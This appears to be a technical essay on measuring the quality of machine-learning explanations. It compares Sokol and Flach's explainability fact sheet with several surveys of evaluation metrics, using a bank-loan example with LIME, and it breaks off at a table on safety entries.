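Real data have many overlapping features. A forest might refuse an applicant based on either the number of loans or the total debt. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise warn that removing a feature may not change the output if the model can use a redundant one instead. A developer who reports a soundness score for a list of weights therefore also has to report the baseline and the alterations.

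### Completeness, and a puzzling remark about counterfactuals

Sokol and Flach's main measure of completeness is what they call a support set, the number of cases an explanation applies to divided by the total number of cases. This is easy to compute for a rule. Suppose the bank explains a refusal with the rule that it rejects applicants with more than two loans and an income below £35,000. If 150 of 1,000 applicants fit this description, the support is 0.15.

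The rule may still be wrong about some of the 150 cases it covers, so its correctness needs to be reported alongside its support. If the forest predicts refusal for 135 of them, the rule is correct for 90% of the cases it covers. Dropping the condition on income might raise the support to 0.25 but lower the correctness to 76%. Someone who reports only the support can therefore improve it by making the rule broader, without showing the loss of correctness.

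Subhash and colleagues reproduce a formula by Dandl and colleagues that could supply the second number. It takes a region around the explained case and computes the share of training cases there whose output is close to the original one. They place the formula under robustness, which a reader of the fact sheet would find odd. Dembinsky and colleagues mention the number of cases a rule covers as a possible measure of parsimony.

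Sokol and Flach's discussion of counterfactuals fits badly with their definition of completeness. They write that basic counterfactuals "prioritise completeness over soundness as they are always data point-specific". But under the definition of U2, an explanation specific to one data point has hardly any completeness. The loan counterfactual also gives up no soundness, because the forest's output was acceptance when it was checked for the woman with two loans.

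The two words may have been swapped, or "completeness" may here mean telling the whole truth about one case. The second reading doesn't work well either, since the woman's counterfactual mentions one loan but not the higher income that would also have been enough.

The mistake matters because Sokol and Flach also cite Kulesza and colleagues, who advise choosing completeness over soundness if one can't have both. Eiband and colleagues reply that this depends on the application. A reader who took the remark literally would conclude that counterfactuals follow this advice, when by the definitions they do the opposite. A developer should enter high soundness and low completeness for counterfactuals, unless a test shows that the same change also works for similar applicants.

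### Invariance

Most of the formulas for invariance concern similar cases. Let *x*′ be a case within a distance *r* of *x*, and let ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖ be the distance between their explanations. If an explanation is a list of weights, this can be the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Subhash and colleagues give these measures, among others:

- **Maximum sensitivity** is the largest ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖ for any *x*′ within *r*.
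- **Local stability** is the largest value of ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, so a change in the explanation counts for more when the change in the case was small. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- **Average sensitivity**, which comes from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), is the average of ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖ over randomly chosen *x*′.

Suppose a tester compares an applicant's explanation with those of ten similar applicants. Under method A, the explanation changes by 0.01 for nine of them and by 0.20 for the tenth. Under method B, it changes by 0.05 for all ten. Method A has the better average (0.029 against 0.05) but a much worse maximum. The average suits a bank that wants most of its letters to be consistent, but the maximum is better if the bank worries about a single applicant comparing letters with a neighbour, or about somebody searching for an input that produces a misleading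 explanation.

An explanation can also change because the model's behavior does. If the forest treats two similar applicants very differently, a sound explanation must differ too. Subhash and colleagues therefore distinguish the model's sensitivity from the explanation's, and recommend making explanations as robust as they can be while staying faithful.

The maximum model shows that the more stable of two explanations can be the less accurate one. Some methods explain an output by its gradient, the rate at which it changes as each input changes slightly. At (1, 0.99), slight changes affect the output only if they are made to the first input, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) it is (0, 1). The explanation has reversed, although the model outputs 1 in both cases. For this pair, the ratio in the formula for local stability is 100 for the gradient but 1 for the Shapley values, which move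 only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Yet the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to either input, which the Shapley values get wrong.

Retrained models raise a harder problem. Sokol and Flach want explanations of the same case to be comparable across different models trained on the same data. They argue that an explanation should ideally reflect the phenomenon behind the data rather than an artefact of one model. They call conflicting accounts of one event the Rashomon effect and say developers should avoid it.

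Dembinsky and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same effect. They see no reason to expect the same explanation for two models that make the same prediction, because different models can do so for different reasons. Suppose the bank trains two forests on the same records, and one relies on the number of loans while the other relies on total debt. Sound explanations of the two forests have to differ, because the same list would be wrong about at least one.

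For a refused applicant, Dembinsky and colleagues have the better argument, because she needs to know about the forest used to refuse her. A scientist who uses a model to learn about a disease has more reason to want Sokol and Flach's kind of agreement, since she may learn little about the disease from a factor that appears in only one of ten equally good models. But this agreement depends on the models as well as the explanation method, so a developer should report it separately from the comparison of similar cases.

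One test requires explanations to change when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that barely changes can't depend much on what the model learned. Subhash and colleagues report that several kinds of explanation for images were insensitive to the model's parameters. A method could therefore look excellent on S3 because its explanations don't depend on the model.

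Repeated runs are simpler to test. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so the bank could run it 20 times on the woman's application and report how much the weight for active loans varies. Each run needs a different random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. With a fixed seed the variance would be zero, but the list would still depend on the choice of seed.

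### Parsimony

Sokol and Flach describe a parsimonious explanation as one that fills the most gaps in the explainee's knowledge with the fewest arguments. They connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that a speaker should give as much information as necessary and no more. A formula can count the arguments but not the gaps, because the gaps depend on what the explainee already knows.

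For a list of weights, the usual measure is the number of weights that aren't zero. Dembinsky and colleagues found many others, including the depth of a tree, the number of rules in a set, the number of words in a text and even the size of the explanation as a computer file. A count treats a weight of 0.001 like a weight of 0.9. Researchers can ignore weights below some threshold, or use entropy, which several groups, among them Bhatt and colleagues, have applied to explanations:

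entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is feature *k*'s share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, and features with zero weight are left out. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads across the features.

A list of five features might have the weights 0.90, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, and a list of two might have 0.50 and 0.50. The second list is simpler by feature count, but the first is simpler by entropy, at 0.67 against 1.00. The first may well be easier to remember because one feature dominates it, but it takes longer to read.

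Counterfactuals have a similar pair of measures, the number of facts that change and the total size of the changes. Two small changes may add up to less than one large change. The total also depends on units, since someone has to decide how many pounds of change in income count as much as a change of one in the number of loans.

None of these numbers directly measures the effort of reading. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort but concede that all the formulas measure some notion of size. Size and effort do not always match. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, a new concept slowed readers far more than an extra line did.

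### One word, several properties

Much of the confusion is about names. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers can call the same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity". Some of the words on the fact sheet also have several other meanings.

| Word | On the fact sheet | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The explanation holds for other cases | The weights add up to the change in output; the explanation captures all of the model's reasoning; a set of concepts is enough to preserve the model's accuracy |
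| Stability | Repeated runs agree | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Consistency | Similar cases, or retrained models, get similar explanations | Repeated runs agree |
| Fidelity | Soundness and completeness together | Soundness alone; correctness together with coverage of the model's whole reasoning |

In the literature on Integrated Gradients, for example, "completeness" means passing the sum test. The Shapley values for the maximum are complete in that sense but not in the fact sheet's, because they describe the input (1, 1) and would be badly wrong for (1, 0), where the first feature should get all the credit.

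The terms "stability" and "consistency" are even more confusing. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" for what the fact sheet calls "stability", while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local stability belongs under the fact sheet's "consistency". If a developer copied a stability score from a paper into the fact sheet's stability entry, readers might think that repeated runs agree when nobody had repeated a run.

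One property can also have many names. Soundness appears in the literature as faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness and concordance. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability and Dembinsky and colleagues' continuity all concern explanations for similar inputs. A search for any one of these words will miss part of the evidence, so a fact sheet should give the formula along with the name.

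### Three attempts at a common scheme

Subhash and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. They also followed references and searched Google Scholar for the terms they had collected. They included only properties with a mathematical formula, and nearly all of these fell into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. They hope researchers can use such properties to rule out unsuitable methods before paying for a user study.

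Nauta and colleagues had drawn up a longer list from a survey of about 300 papers published over seven years. As Dembinsky and colleagues summarise it, the list has twelve properties in three dimensions:

- **Content:** correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation is specific to what it explains) and covariate complexity (how complex the features in it are).
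- **Presentation:** compactness, composition (the format) and confidence.
- **User:** context, coherence with what the person already knows, and controllability.

Subhash and colleagues say that working from formulas let them reduce the twelve properties to four, but they also consider only properties that a computer can calculate. Controllability, for instance, concerns how a person interacts with an explanation, so a formula for the explanation alone would not capture it.

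Dembinsky and colleagues carried out the largest of the three reviews. They considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a new measure or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 measures in these papers into 41 groups and classified each group by the properties it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how much it interferes with the model or the data. The least intrusive measures only require a tester to look at the explanation, while the most intrusive work only with special data or a specially built model.

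Their seven properties are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity directly, two measure coverage, two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute the small numbers partly to how simple those properties are to measure, and take the variety for fidelity as a sign that nobody has found a generally accepted approach.

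The three schemes correspond to the fact sheet roughly as follows.

| Fact sheet | Subhash and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Faithfulness | Correctness | Fidelity |
| Completeness | No group of its own | Completeness, but of the model's reasoning | No exact match |
| Consistency for similar cases | Robustness | Continuity | Continuity |
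| Consistency across retrained models | Partly under robustness | Consistency | Left out of the definition |
| Stability | No group of its own | Consistency | Consistency |
| Parsimony | Complexity | Compactness | Parsimony |

Completeness fares worst. It concerns whether an explanation holds for other cases, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues' coverage concerns whether a method can produce an explanation for every case. LIME could have full coverage even though each of its lists holds for only one applicant. Completeness is still worth asking about, because people apply explanations to cases they don't fit. For example, the woman's brother, who also has three loans, may read her letter and pay one off.

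The schemes also differ on whether to separate two kinds of error in an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues group correctness and completeness (capturing all the reasoning) under fidelity because they find the two hard to evaluate in isolation. Subhash and colleagues separate irrelevant features from missing ones where the formulas allow it. This separation seems worth keeping. In the maximum example, the same explanation got the worst possible score on comprehensiveness and the best possible score on insufficiency, and a combined score would have hidden this difference. It would also be less useful to the loan applicant and the scientist, who care about different errors.

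### Trading one property for another

A poor explanation can easily score well on any one of these properties. Dembinsky and colleagues imagine an explanation that names the same concept for every input. It is short, never varies between runs and gives similar cases the same answer, but it hardly describes the model. A heat map that highlights a whole photograph leaves out nothing relevant, but it is useless. Dembinsky and colleagues would put fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, though they say the order may change with the application.

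Improving one property doesn't always worsen another. Subhash and colleagues report that averaging explanations over nearby inputs can make them both more stable and more faithful. In the maximum model, for example, averaging the gradients evenly around (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average also describes the neighbourhood as a whole better. If both inputs vary independently by similar small amounts around (1, 1), its mean squared error is half that of either single gradient. Very close to (1, 0.99), however, the single gradient remains exact and the average is wrong. So whether averaging reduces soundness depends on how large a neighbourhood the explanation is supposed to describe.

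There is much less evidence about how often the measures agree on real models. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test their 41 groups against each other, and they leave to future work when measures agree, when they contradict each other and what trade-offs they impose. Some researchers combine several scores into one with a weighted sum or a harmonic mean, but there is no consensus on how to do it. If a combined score were used in the maximum example, the winner would depend on the weights someone chose.

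A measure is also less informative when a method optimises for it. Many counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so a small change in the result shows mainly that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They advise using several complementary measures with different reasonable settings. They also advise comparing the scores with those of random explanations, since few measures have an accepted threshold for a good result.

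With that advice, the entries for the bank's importance lists might read:

- **U1 Soundness:** infidelity 0.004, averaged over 500 refused applicants, with 200 altered copies of each. Every copy has one to three facts replaced by those of a typical accepted applicant. Random lists score 0.011.
- **U2 Completeness:** each list describes one applicant. Nobody has tested it on others.
- **S3 Invariance:** over 20 runs with different seeds, the largest weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. For the ten most similar applicants, the list changes by 0.05 on average and 0.20 at most. Not tested on retrained forests.
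- **U11 Parsimony:** at most five of ten weights are not zero.

A rival method with an infidelity of 0.002 would be sounder by this measure only if its developers had used the same forest and altered the applications in the same way.

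## The fields that depend on the person receiving the explanation

The bank can compute how closely a list of weights follows its forest without showing the list to anybody, but it can't compute whether the list will surprise an applicant or whether she can act on what it contains. Sokol and Flach cover these questions in eight usability fields, U3 to U10, many of which they took from research on how people explain things to each other.

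Sokol and Flach drew much of that research from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. Miller complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Sokol and Flach also draw on Grice's maxims. Besides the rule behind parsimony, these include claiming only what one has evidence for, being clear, and being relevant. Sokol and Flach connect evidence with soundness, clarity with context, and relevance with personalisation.

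### Context, control, action and time

An explanation has context (U3, Sokol and Flach's "contextfullness") if it comes with the conditions under which it holds, its oddities, and its similarities to other cases. The explainee can then judge how far to generalise it. The field also covers how much each cause matters, which readers can rarely infer from the order of a list. In the letter to the woman with three loans, the bank might add that having one loan fewer is enough only for people older than 25. Her brother, who also has three loans but is 22, would then know not to rely on her letter.

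Interactiveness (U4) concerns how much control the explainee has. She should be able to ask about a particular fact, change the amount of detail and take back a mistaken answer. This follows from Miller's finding that explanations are social exchanges in which the explainer adapts to what the other person seems to believe. If the woman asks about her salary, the program should be able to reply that £38,000 would have been enough.

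Actionability (U5) reflects people's preference for explanations they can use as guidelines. For a loan applicant, the number of active loans is therefore a better reason to give than age, which the applicant can't change. Sokol and Flach cite computing papers for this preference, and Miller describes a related psychology experiment. Participants read about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious. He had stopped at a bar, and three events outside his control had also delayed him. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. What counts as actionable still depends on the person. An applicant who can't afford to pay off a loan gains little from learning that doing so would help.

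Chronology (U6) is the preference for recent causes. Sokol and Flach imagine an applicant with three loans who could get a new one by paying off any of them, and they expect her to find the latest loan the most natural reason for the refusal. Miller's review supports this only in part. He reports that people more readily imagine a different outcome for recent events than for earlier ones. But he also describes experiments on chains of events, where each event made the next possible, and people had little preference for the recent event when the events were of the same type. The three loans are of the same type but don't form such a chain, so this finding weakens the example without refuting it. Chronology may also conflict with actionability. If the applicant owes £6,000 on her newest loan and £300 on her oldest, she should probably pay off the oldest.

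### What the explainee already believes

Coherence (U7) means that an explanation is consistent with the explainee's prior knowledge. Miller cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued that people more readily accept explanations that fit their beliefs. Sokol and Flach add that people who expected a prediction mostly don't care about the reasoning behind it, while people who didn't expect it compare the explanation with their own understanding of the subject. They call coherence highly subjective but say explanations must at least respect universal laws, such as the order of numbers. For example, an explanation that requires an income both above £38,000 and below £30,000 is incoherent to everyone.

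Novelty (U8) means pointing out something surprising or abnormal. Miller's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed oxygen as well as faulty seals, but "there was oxygen in the atmosphere" is a poor explanation because that is true of every launch. The field combines being rare with being unknown to the reader, although a reader may already know a rare fact. A program can calculate that only 4% of applicants have missed a payment, but not whether the woman remembers missing hers. Rarity is also a poor guide to importance. In LIME's list, the missed payment has only a third of the weight of the active loans, so a letter that highlighted it would draw her attention to a minor reason.

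Complexity (U9) should suit the recipient. If nobody can adjust it, Sokol and Flach want the explanation to be as simple as possible, so a patient should hear about symptoms rather than the biological processes behind them. They also cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who found that people like explanations with few causes. As Miller describes her experiments, participants chose between one disease that explained all of a patient's symptoms and several separate diseases that together did the same. Suppose one disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and two others, independent of each other, affect 1 in 20 each. Then 1 person in 400 has both of the others, which makes the pair 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. Lombrozo's participants still leaned towards the single cause in such cases, though less so when she told them how common each disease was, and less again when she gave them the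 probability of the combination. So a bank that gives one reason for a decision when two mattered may mislead its customers even if the explanation satisfies them.

The bank also can't easily guess who wants a simple explanation. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021) describes a user study by Millecamp and colleagues in which people with little musical expertise preferred simple explanations. But people preferred to see all the explanations at once whether or not they enjoyed demanding thought.

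Personalisation (U10) means adjusting the explanation to the individual, either during a conversation or by giving the program information about them beforehand. Grice's maxim of relevance applies because relevance depends on what the listener already knows. Sokol and Flach call personalisation the most difficult criterion to satisfy and write that coherence, novelty and complexity all depend on it. Without some model of the explainee's beliefs, a program cannot check whether an explanation is consistent with them or adds anything new.

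### Two applicants with the same record

Suppose Maria and Tom have the same record as the woman, so her two counterfactuals, about the loan and the income, are true of them too. Maria believes banks refuse people who have borrowed too much, while Tom believes they refuse people on low pay.

If the bank tells both of them about the loan, Maria learns little she didn't expect, while Tom learns something new that he may not believe. If it tells them about the income, the explanation is coherent for Tom and novel for Maria. The method, the forest and the records are the same in all four cases, so the differences in coherence (U7) and novelty (U8) can only come from the reader's beliefs.

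Sokol and Flach recognise that coherence and novelty are in tension. They advise staying consistent with the explainee's mental model "as long as it is correct". Tom's model is partly correct, since pay does count. But if the bank sends him the true sentence about income, he may conclude that only pay matters. He could then spend years trying to earn another £8,000 when he could have paid off a loan instead. A bank that chose explanations by how readily customers accepted them would send him that sentence.

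Interaction is of limited help. Tom could ask the program what else would have changed the decision, but if he thinks that only pay matters, he has little reason to ask about his loans. The bank could ask him what he believes before explaining the decision, but it would then need a program that can use his answer.

### What a sheet can record before anyone reads the explanation

Developers usually fill in a fact sheet without knowing who will receive the explanations. They can truthfully describe what their program does, but not its effect on a reader they have never met. For the loan program, the division might look like this:

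| Field | What developers can enter in advance | What depends on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| U3 Context | The program prints the age range in which the counterfactual holds | Whether she sees that it excludes her brother |
| U4 Interactiveness | Users can ask about any of the ten facts | Whether she knows which fact to ask about |
| U5 Actionability | The bank can mark facts, such as age, as unchangeable | Whether she can afford to pay off a loan |
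| U6 Chronology | The program lists the newest loan first | Whether the newest loan seems to her the natural reason |
| U7 Coherence | Conditions never contradict each other; the program has no information about beliefs | Whether the explanation fits what she believes |
| U8 Novelty | The program marks values that fewer than 5% of applicants have | Whether the fact is news to her |
| U9 Complexity | Users can choose between one and two changes | Whether she can follow the result |
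| U10 Personalisation | None | Whether the standard letter suits her |

Sokol and Flach note that actionability and chronology usually depend on the dataset, and that someone can add them by hand by marking which features people can change and putting the dated features in order. Marking the dataset can't produce coherence, because coherence depends on the person receiving the explanation, and Maria and Tom have the same data.

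"Explainability Fact Sheets" includes a sheet for LIME, which states that the method doesn't model coherence, doesn't consider novelty and can't personalise its explanations. These entries describe the program accurately, but a reader could easily mistake them for descriptions of the explanations it produces. An explanation may be coherent to someone even if the program does nothing to make it so. Maria, for example, would find LIME's list, with active loans at the top, entirely coherent.

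### The whole truth or nothing but the truth

Explanations can also contain all the right information and still fail to change what people believe. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied this with a music recommender. The recommender chose artists based on the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and it chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, heard up to eight recommended songs. They received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

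Kulesza and colleagues define soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth" about the system. They lowered soundness by explaining the recommender's song choice with a simpler tree than the recommender used, and lowered completeness by leaving parts of the system out of the explanation. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

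| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information that varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | A sample of the actual trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview | Three of the four best scores; most trust |
| Medium / medium | One tree that imitated them | 10 listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High / low | A sample of the actual trees | 5 listeners | Among the worst scores; high perceived effort |
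| Low / high | A tree with a single question | 15 listeners, certainty, an overview | Second-best average score; best balance of benefit and effort; the three lowest trust ratings |

The two groups with high completeness mentioned an average of 5.5 song features that the system really used and 4.6 that it didn't. The other participants averaged 4.3 and 6.3. High soundness had a cost, since people who saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others. Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete. If users won't put in the effort, they would reduce soundness first. (Miller reports that the fullest explanations came at the expense of the balance between cost and benefit, but Kulesza and colleagues found this balance surprisingly good.)

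Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The advice also doesn't apply to completeness in the fact sheet (U2), which means that an explanation holds for other cases, something the study didn't test. Telling the woman about the forest's other inputs would make her explanation more complete in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, but it wouldn't make her counterfactual true of more applicants.

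Participants with the one-question tree had the simplest account of the song choice and trusted it least, and one of them couldn't see why loudness kept coming up. This counts against making explanations as simple as possible by default, at least when simplifying them misdescribes the model. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also cites two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

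Participants also held on to their prior beliefs. All of them had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but every one at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. A bank that prints all ten facts in its letter therefore can't assume that applicants will believe it used nothing else.

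### Aims without weights

Sokol and Flach treat the functional and operational fields as descriptions of a particular method, but the usability fields as general aims that every method should try to satisfy. They also admit that many of the properties on the sheet can't be achieved together and that a property's importance often depends on the application. For Tom, neither counterfactual is both the more coherent and the more novel, so at least these two aims need to be ranked.

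The form doesn't provide a total score, so one could object that it can't rank methods. Suppose one program lets applicants ask about any fact but ignores dates, while another puts the newest loan first but can't take questions. A buyer can't tell from the two fact sheets which program is better unless one is at least as good as the other in every field. A total score wouldn't help without a reason for the weights, and no fixed weights would suit every buyer. A bank that explains its refusals only by post has no use for a program that takes questions, while a bank whose staff explain refusals in person might value that feature above everything else.

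Sokol and Flach address the related criticism that many fields have no single correct answer. They argue that a qualitative discussion still makes a method more transparent, because readers can judge whether the developers' reasons apply to their own case. In his slides, Sokol similarly tells developers to choose between competing properties and justify the choice. This is a good defence of fields that nobody can measure, but it leaves the ranking to the reader. That seems right for a reference document, as long as nobody presents a nearly complete fact sheet as evidence of a good explanation.

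### A definition that includes the explainee

A completed sheet doesn't show that the thing it describes is an explanation. The bank could fill one in for a printout of its forest that ran to thousands of pages. The entries would include "ante-hoc" and "global", and no field would disqualify the printout. Sokol lists this gap among the challenges in his slides, writing that the taxonomy "does not define explainability".

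Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as insights that lead to understanding. Reaching these insights requires reasoning about transparent information from the model, in light of the explainee's background knowledge and within a particular context. Either the explainee or a program can do this reasoning.

They illustrate this with decision trees. A small tree is transparent, and a person who knows how to follow its branches and what its features mean can reason about it unaided. A tree with 500 branches is just as transparent, but most people can't reason about one that large, so it explains little to them. A program can still explain a decision by finding a neighbouring branch that leads to the opposite decision and reporting how the two differ. For the woman, it might report the number of loans.

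Understanding has to go beyond recall. Sokol and Flach point out that a student can memorise a textbook and pass an exam, yet be unable to solve a related problem. They also hold that a person can reproduce a model's steps without understanding them, so they would question explainees about what they have learned. The bank could ask Tom whether the forest would accept a colleague with the same record but only one loan. If he says no because the colleague earns as little as he does, he hasn't understood the decision, even if he found the letter clear.

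The definition fixes part of the fact sheet. It rules out the printout as an explanation for nearly all readers, and it gives the usability fields a common purpose, since coherence or brevity matters only if it helps somebody understand. It can also justify some loss of soundness. An underground map misrepresents distances, as Sokol and Flach observe, but passengers can still use it to find their way.

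However, the definition doesn't help a developer fill in U7, U8 or U10. If understanding depends on background knowledge, nobody can call a method explainable without saying to whom. Sokol and Flach concede that background knowledge and mental models are vague concepts and are hard to extract from people. These three fields, and everything in the last column of the loan program's table, therefore describe a deployment, meaning a method in use with particular people for a particular purpose.

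Sokol's slides distinguish the general approach, the algorithm and the implementation, and deployment could be a fourth level. The bank, rather than the developers, would fill it in, recording who its applicants are, what a sample of them believed about refusals before they read their letters, and which new cases they could judge correctly afterwards. Sokol and Vogt later made a similar division when they proposed testing an algorithm separately from the exchange through which it reaches people. A developer who had surveyed a typical audience could still report the results on the method's own sheet, but they would be evidence about that audience, and another bank's customers may hold different beliefs.

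Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition also refers to people, but "in understandable terms" only requires the terms to be understandable. "You would have got the loan on £38,000" arguably satisfies it, because Tom knows what every word means. The same explanation fails Sokol and Flach's 2021 definition if he concludes that his loans don't matter. Their definition is stricter, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough, and they doubt that all explainees would agree on what understanding is. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer more concrete tests. Researchers could adapt one of them, forward simulation, to the stricter definition if they used real applicants and new cases different enough from the applicants' own that repeating the letter wouldn't be enough.

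## The fact sheet for LIME, checked against later evidence

Sokol and Flach filled in their own fact sheet for LIME and published it with their paper in January 2020. LIME is a good example because many other researchers have tested it, some before the sheet appeared, so readers can compare the entries with independent results.

### How LIME works

LIME fits its simple model around a case in five steps:

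1. Describe the case in readable features. These are words for a text and patches for a photograph. For a table, the official code sorts each number into a bin, such as an income between £22,000 and £31,000.
2. Make altered copies of the case, in which some of these features are missing or different.
3. Run every copy through the model and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
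5. Pick a few features and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a formula. The explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²)

Here *f* is the complex model, *z* is a copy and *z*′ is the same copy described in readable features. *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. In practice it is zero if *g* uses at most *K* features and infinite otherwise, so it limits the length of the list. Finding the best *K* features would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen features.

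Suppose LIME uses three readable features to describe the woman with three loans, and makes only four copies. The squared distance is the number of features that differ, and σ² is 2. In the table, 1 means the copy's value is the same as the woman's or in the same bin.

| Application | Loans | Income | Missed payment | Forest's score | Weight π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
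| Copy A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Copy B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Copy C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Copy D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The sum 0.64 − 0.12 × loans − 0.07 × income − 0.04 × missed payment gives all five scores exactly, and its weights are the ones on her list. A real run uses thousands of copies, and the sum never fits them all exactly. If the forest had scored copy D at 0.70, no weighted sum would fit all five applications, and LIME would penalize an error on copy D less than an equal error on copy A.

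The −0.07 is a comparison between an income in the woman's bin and incomes outside it, both lower and higher, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would help. The fact sheet is right that LIME's explanations can't guide a person's actions precisely.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of altered copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by a large image classifier took about ten minutes. They also concede that switching patches of a photograph on and off can't explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", and that a weighted sum can't match a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case.

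### Randomness that comes from the code

In the LIME paper, the randomness comes from sampling the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise because it weights the copies by distance. Sokol and Flach's entries for caveats (F9) and invariance (S3) record another source of randomness, which comes from the code and affects only tabular data.

The code puts the numbers into bins before it makes the copies. Each copy has an income range, such as "between £22,000 and £31,000", but the forest needs an exact figure, so the code draws one at random from the bin. Suppose two copies match the woman's application in every bin. One gets an income of £23,000 and a score of 0.36, and the other gets £30,500 and 0.42. LIME has to fit two identical descriptions with different scores. On the next run the code draws other incomes, and the weights change.

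In *bLIMEy*, Sokol and colleagues (2019) explain why this doesn't happen with text or photographs. A list of the words to keep produces only one altered text, but a bin covers many possible incomes. They suggest making the copies first and sorting them into bins afterwards, so that each copy's income is known. This only works if the copies stay close to the case and still include some that the model classifies differently.

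According to F9, binning first also spreads the copies over the whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood, so LIME depends on the distance weights to keep the explanation local. As Sokol and colleagues point out, Laugel and colleagues tried to improve LIME's sampling for tables but switched the binning off for their experiments, so their results don't carry over to the default version.

The sheet's statement that the code draws incomes uniformly from the bin needs correcting. *bLIMEy*, which Sokol and Flach co-wrote, describes a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. Uniform sampling would make £22,500 as likely as £27,000, whereas the normal distribution makes incomes near the bin's average more common. The difference is small, but anyone reproducing LIME from the sheet would need to check the code.

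### Three places to measure error

For soundness (U1), the sheet calls for the mean squared error near the explained case, near the closest decision boundary and over the whole dataset.

An example with a single feature shows why one error figure isn't enough. Suppose a model gives everyone with an income above £30,000 a score of 0.9 and everyone below it 0.1. For an applicant who earns £40,000, LIME makes copies with incomes between £35,000 and £45,000. The model scores all of them 0.9, so the best fit is a constant 0.9, with zero weight on income. The mean squared error is 0 around the applicant. It rises to 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 if the test cases lie evenly on both sides of £30,000, because the constant is wrong by 0.8 for half of them. It is 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16 on a dataset where a quarter of the people earn less than £30,000.

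By comparison, the straight line that best fits the model between £20,000 and £40,000 passes through 0.5 at £30,000 and rises by 0.06 for every £1,000.

| Where the error is measured | Constant 0.9 | Sloping line |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes from £35,000 to £45,000 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Incomes from £20,000 to £40,000 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The line gives the applicant an impossible score of 1.1, but it shows that income matters. A developer who reported only the error around the applicant would choose the constant. The applicant would then be told that her income has no effect, although she would lose the loan if it fell by a little over £10,000. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, confirm that LIME itself can have this problem, since its simple model may degenerate when the neighbourhood becomes too small.

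Measuring near the decision boundary takes some work because someone has to find the boundary first. Sokol and colleagues show that some ways of making copies of a case rarely reach the boundary when the case is far from it. Requiring three measurements is probably the best idea on the sheet, but U1 contains no results. A bank that reads it learns how to test LIME, but not how large the errors usually are or how large an error it should accept.

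### The safety and validation entries

| Field | What it asks | Entry for LIME |
|---|---|---|
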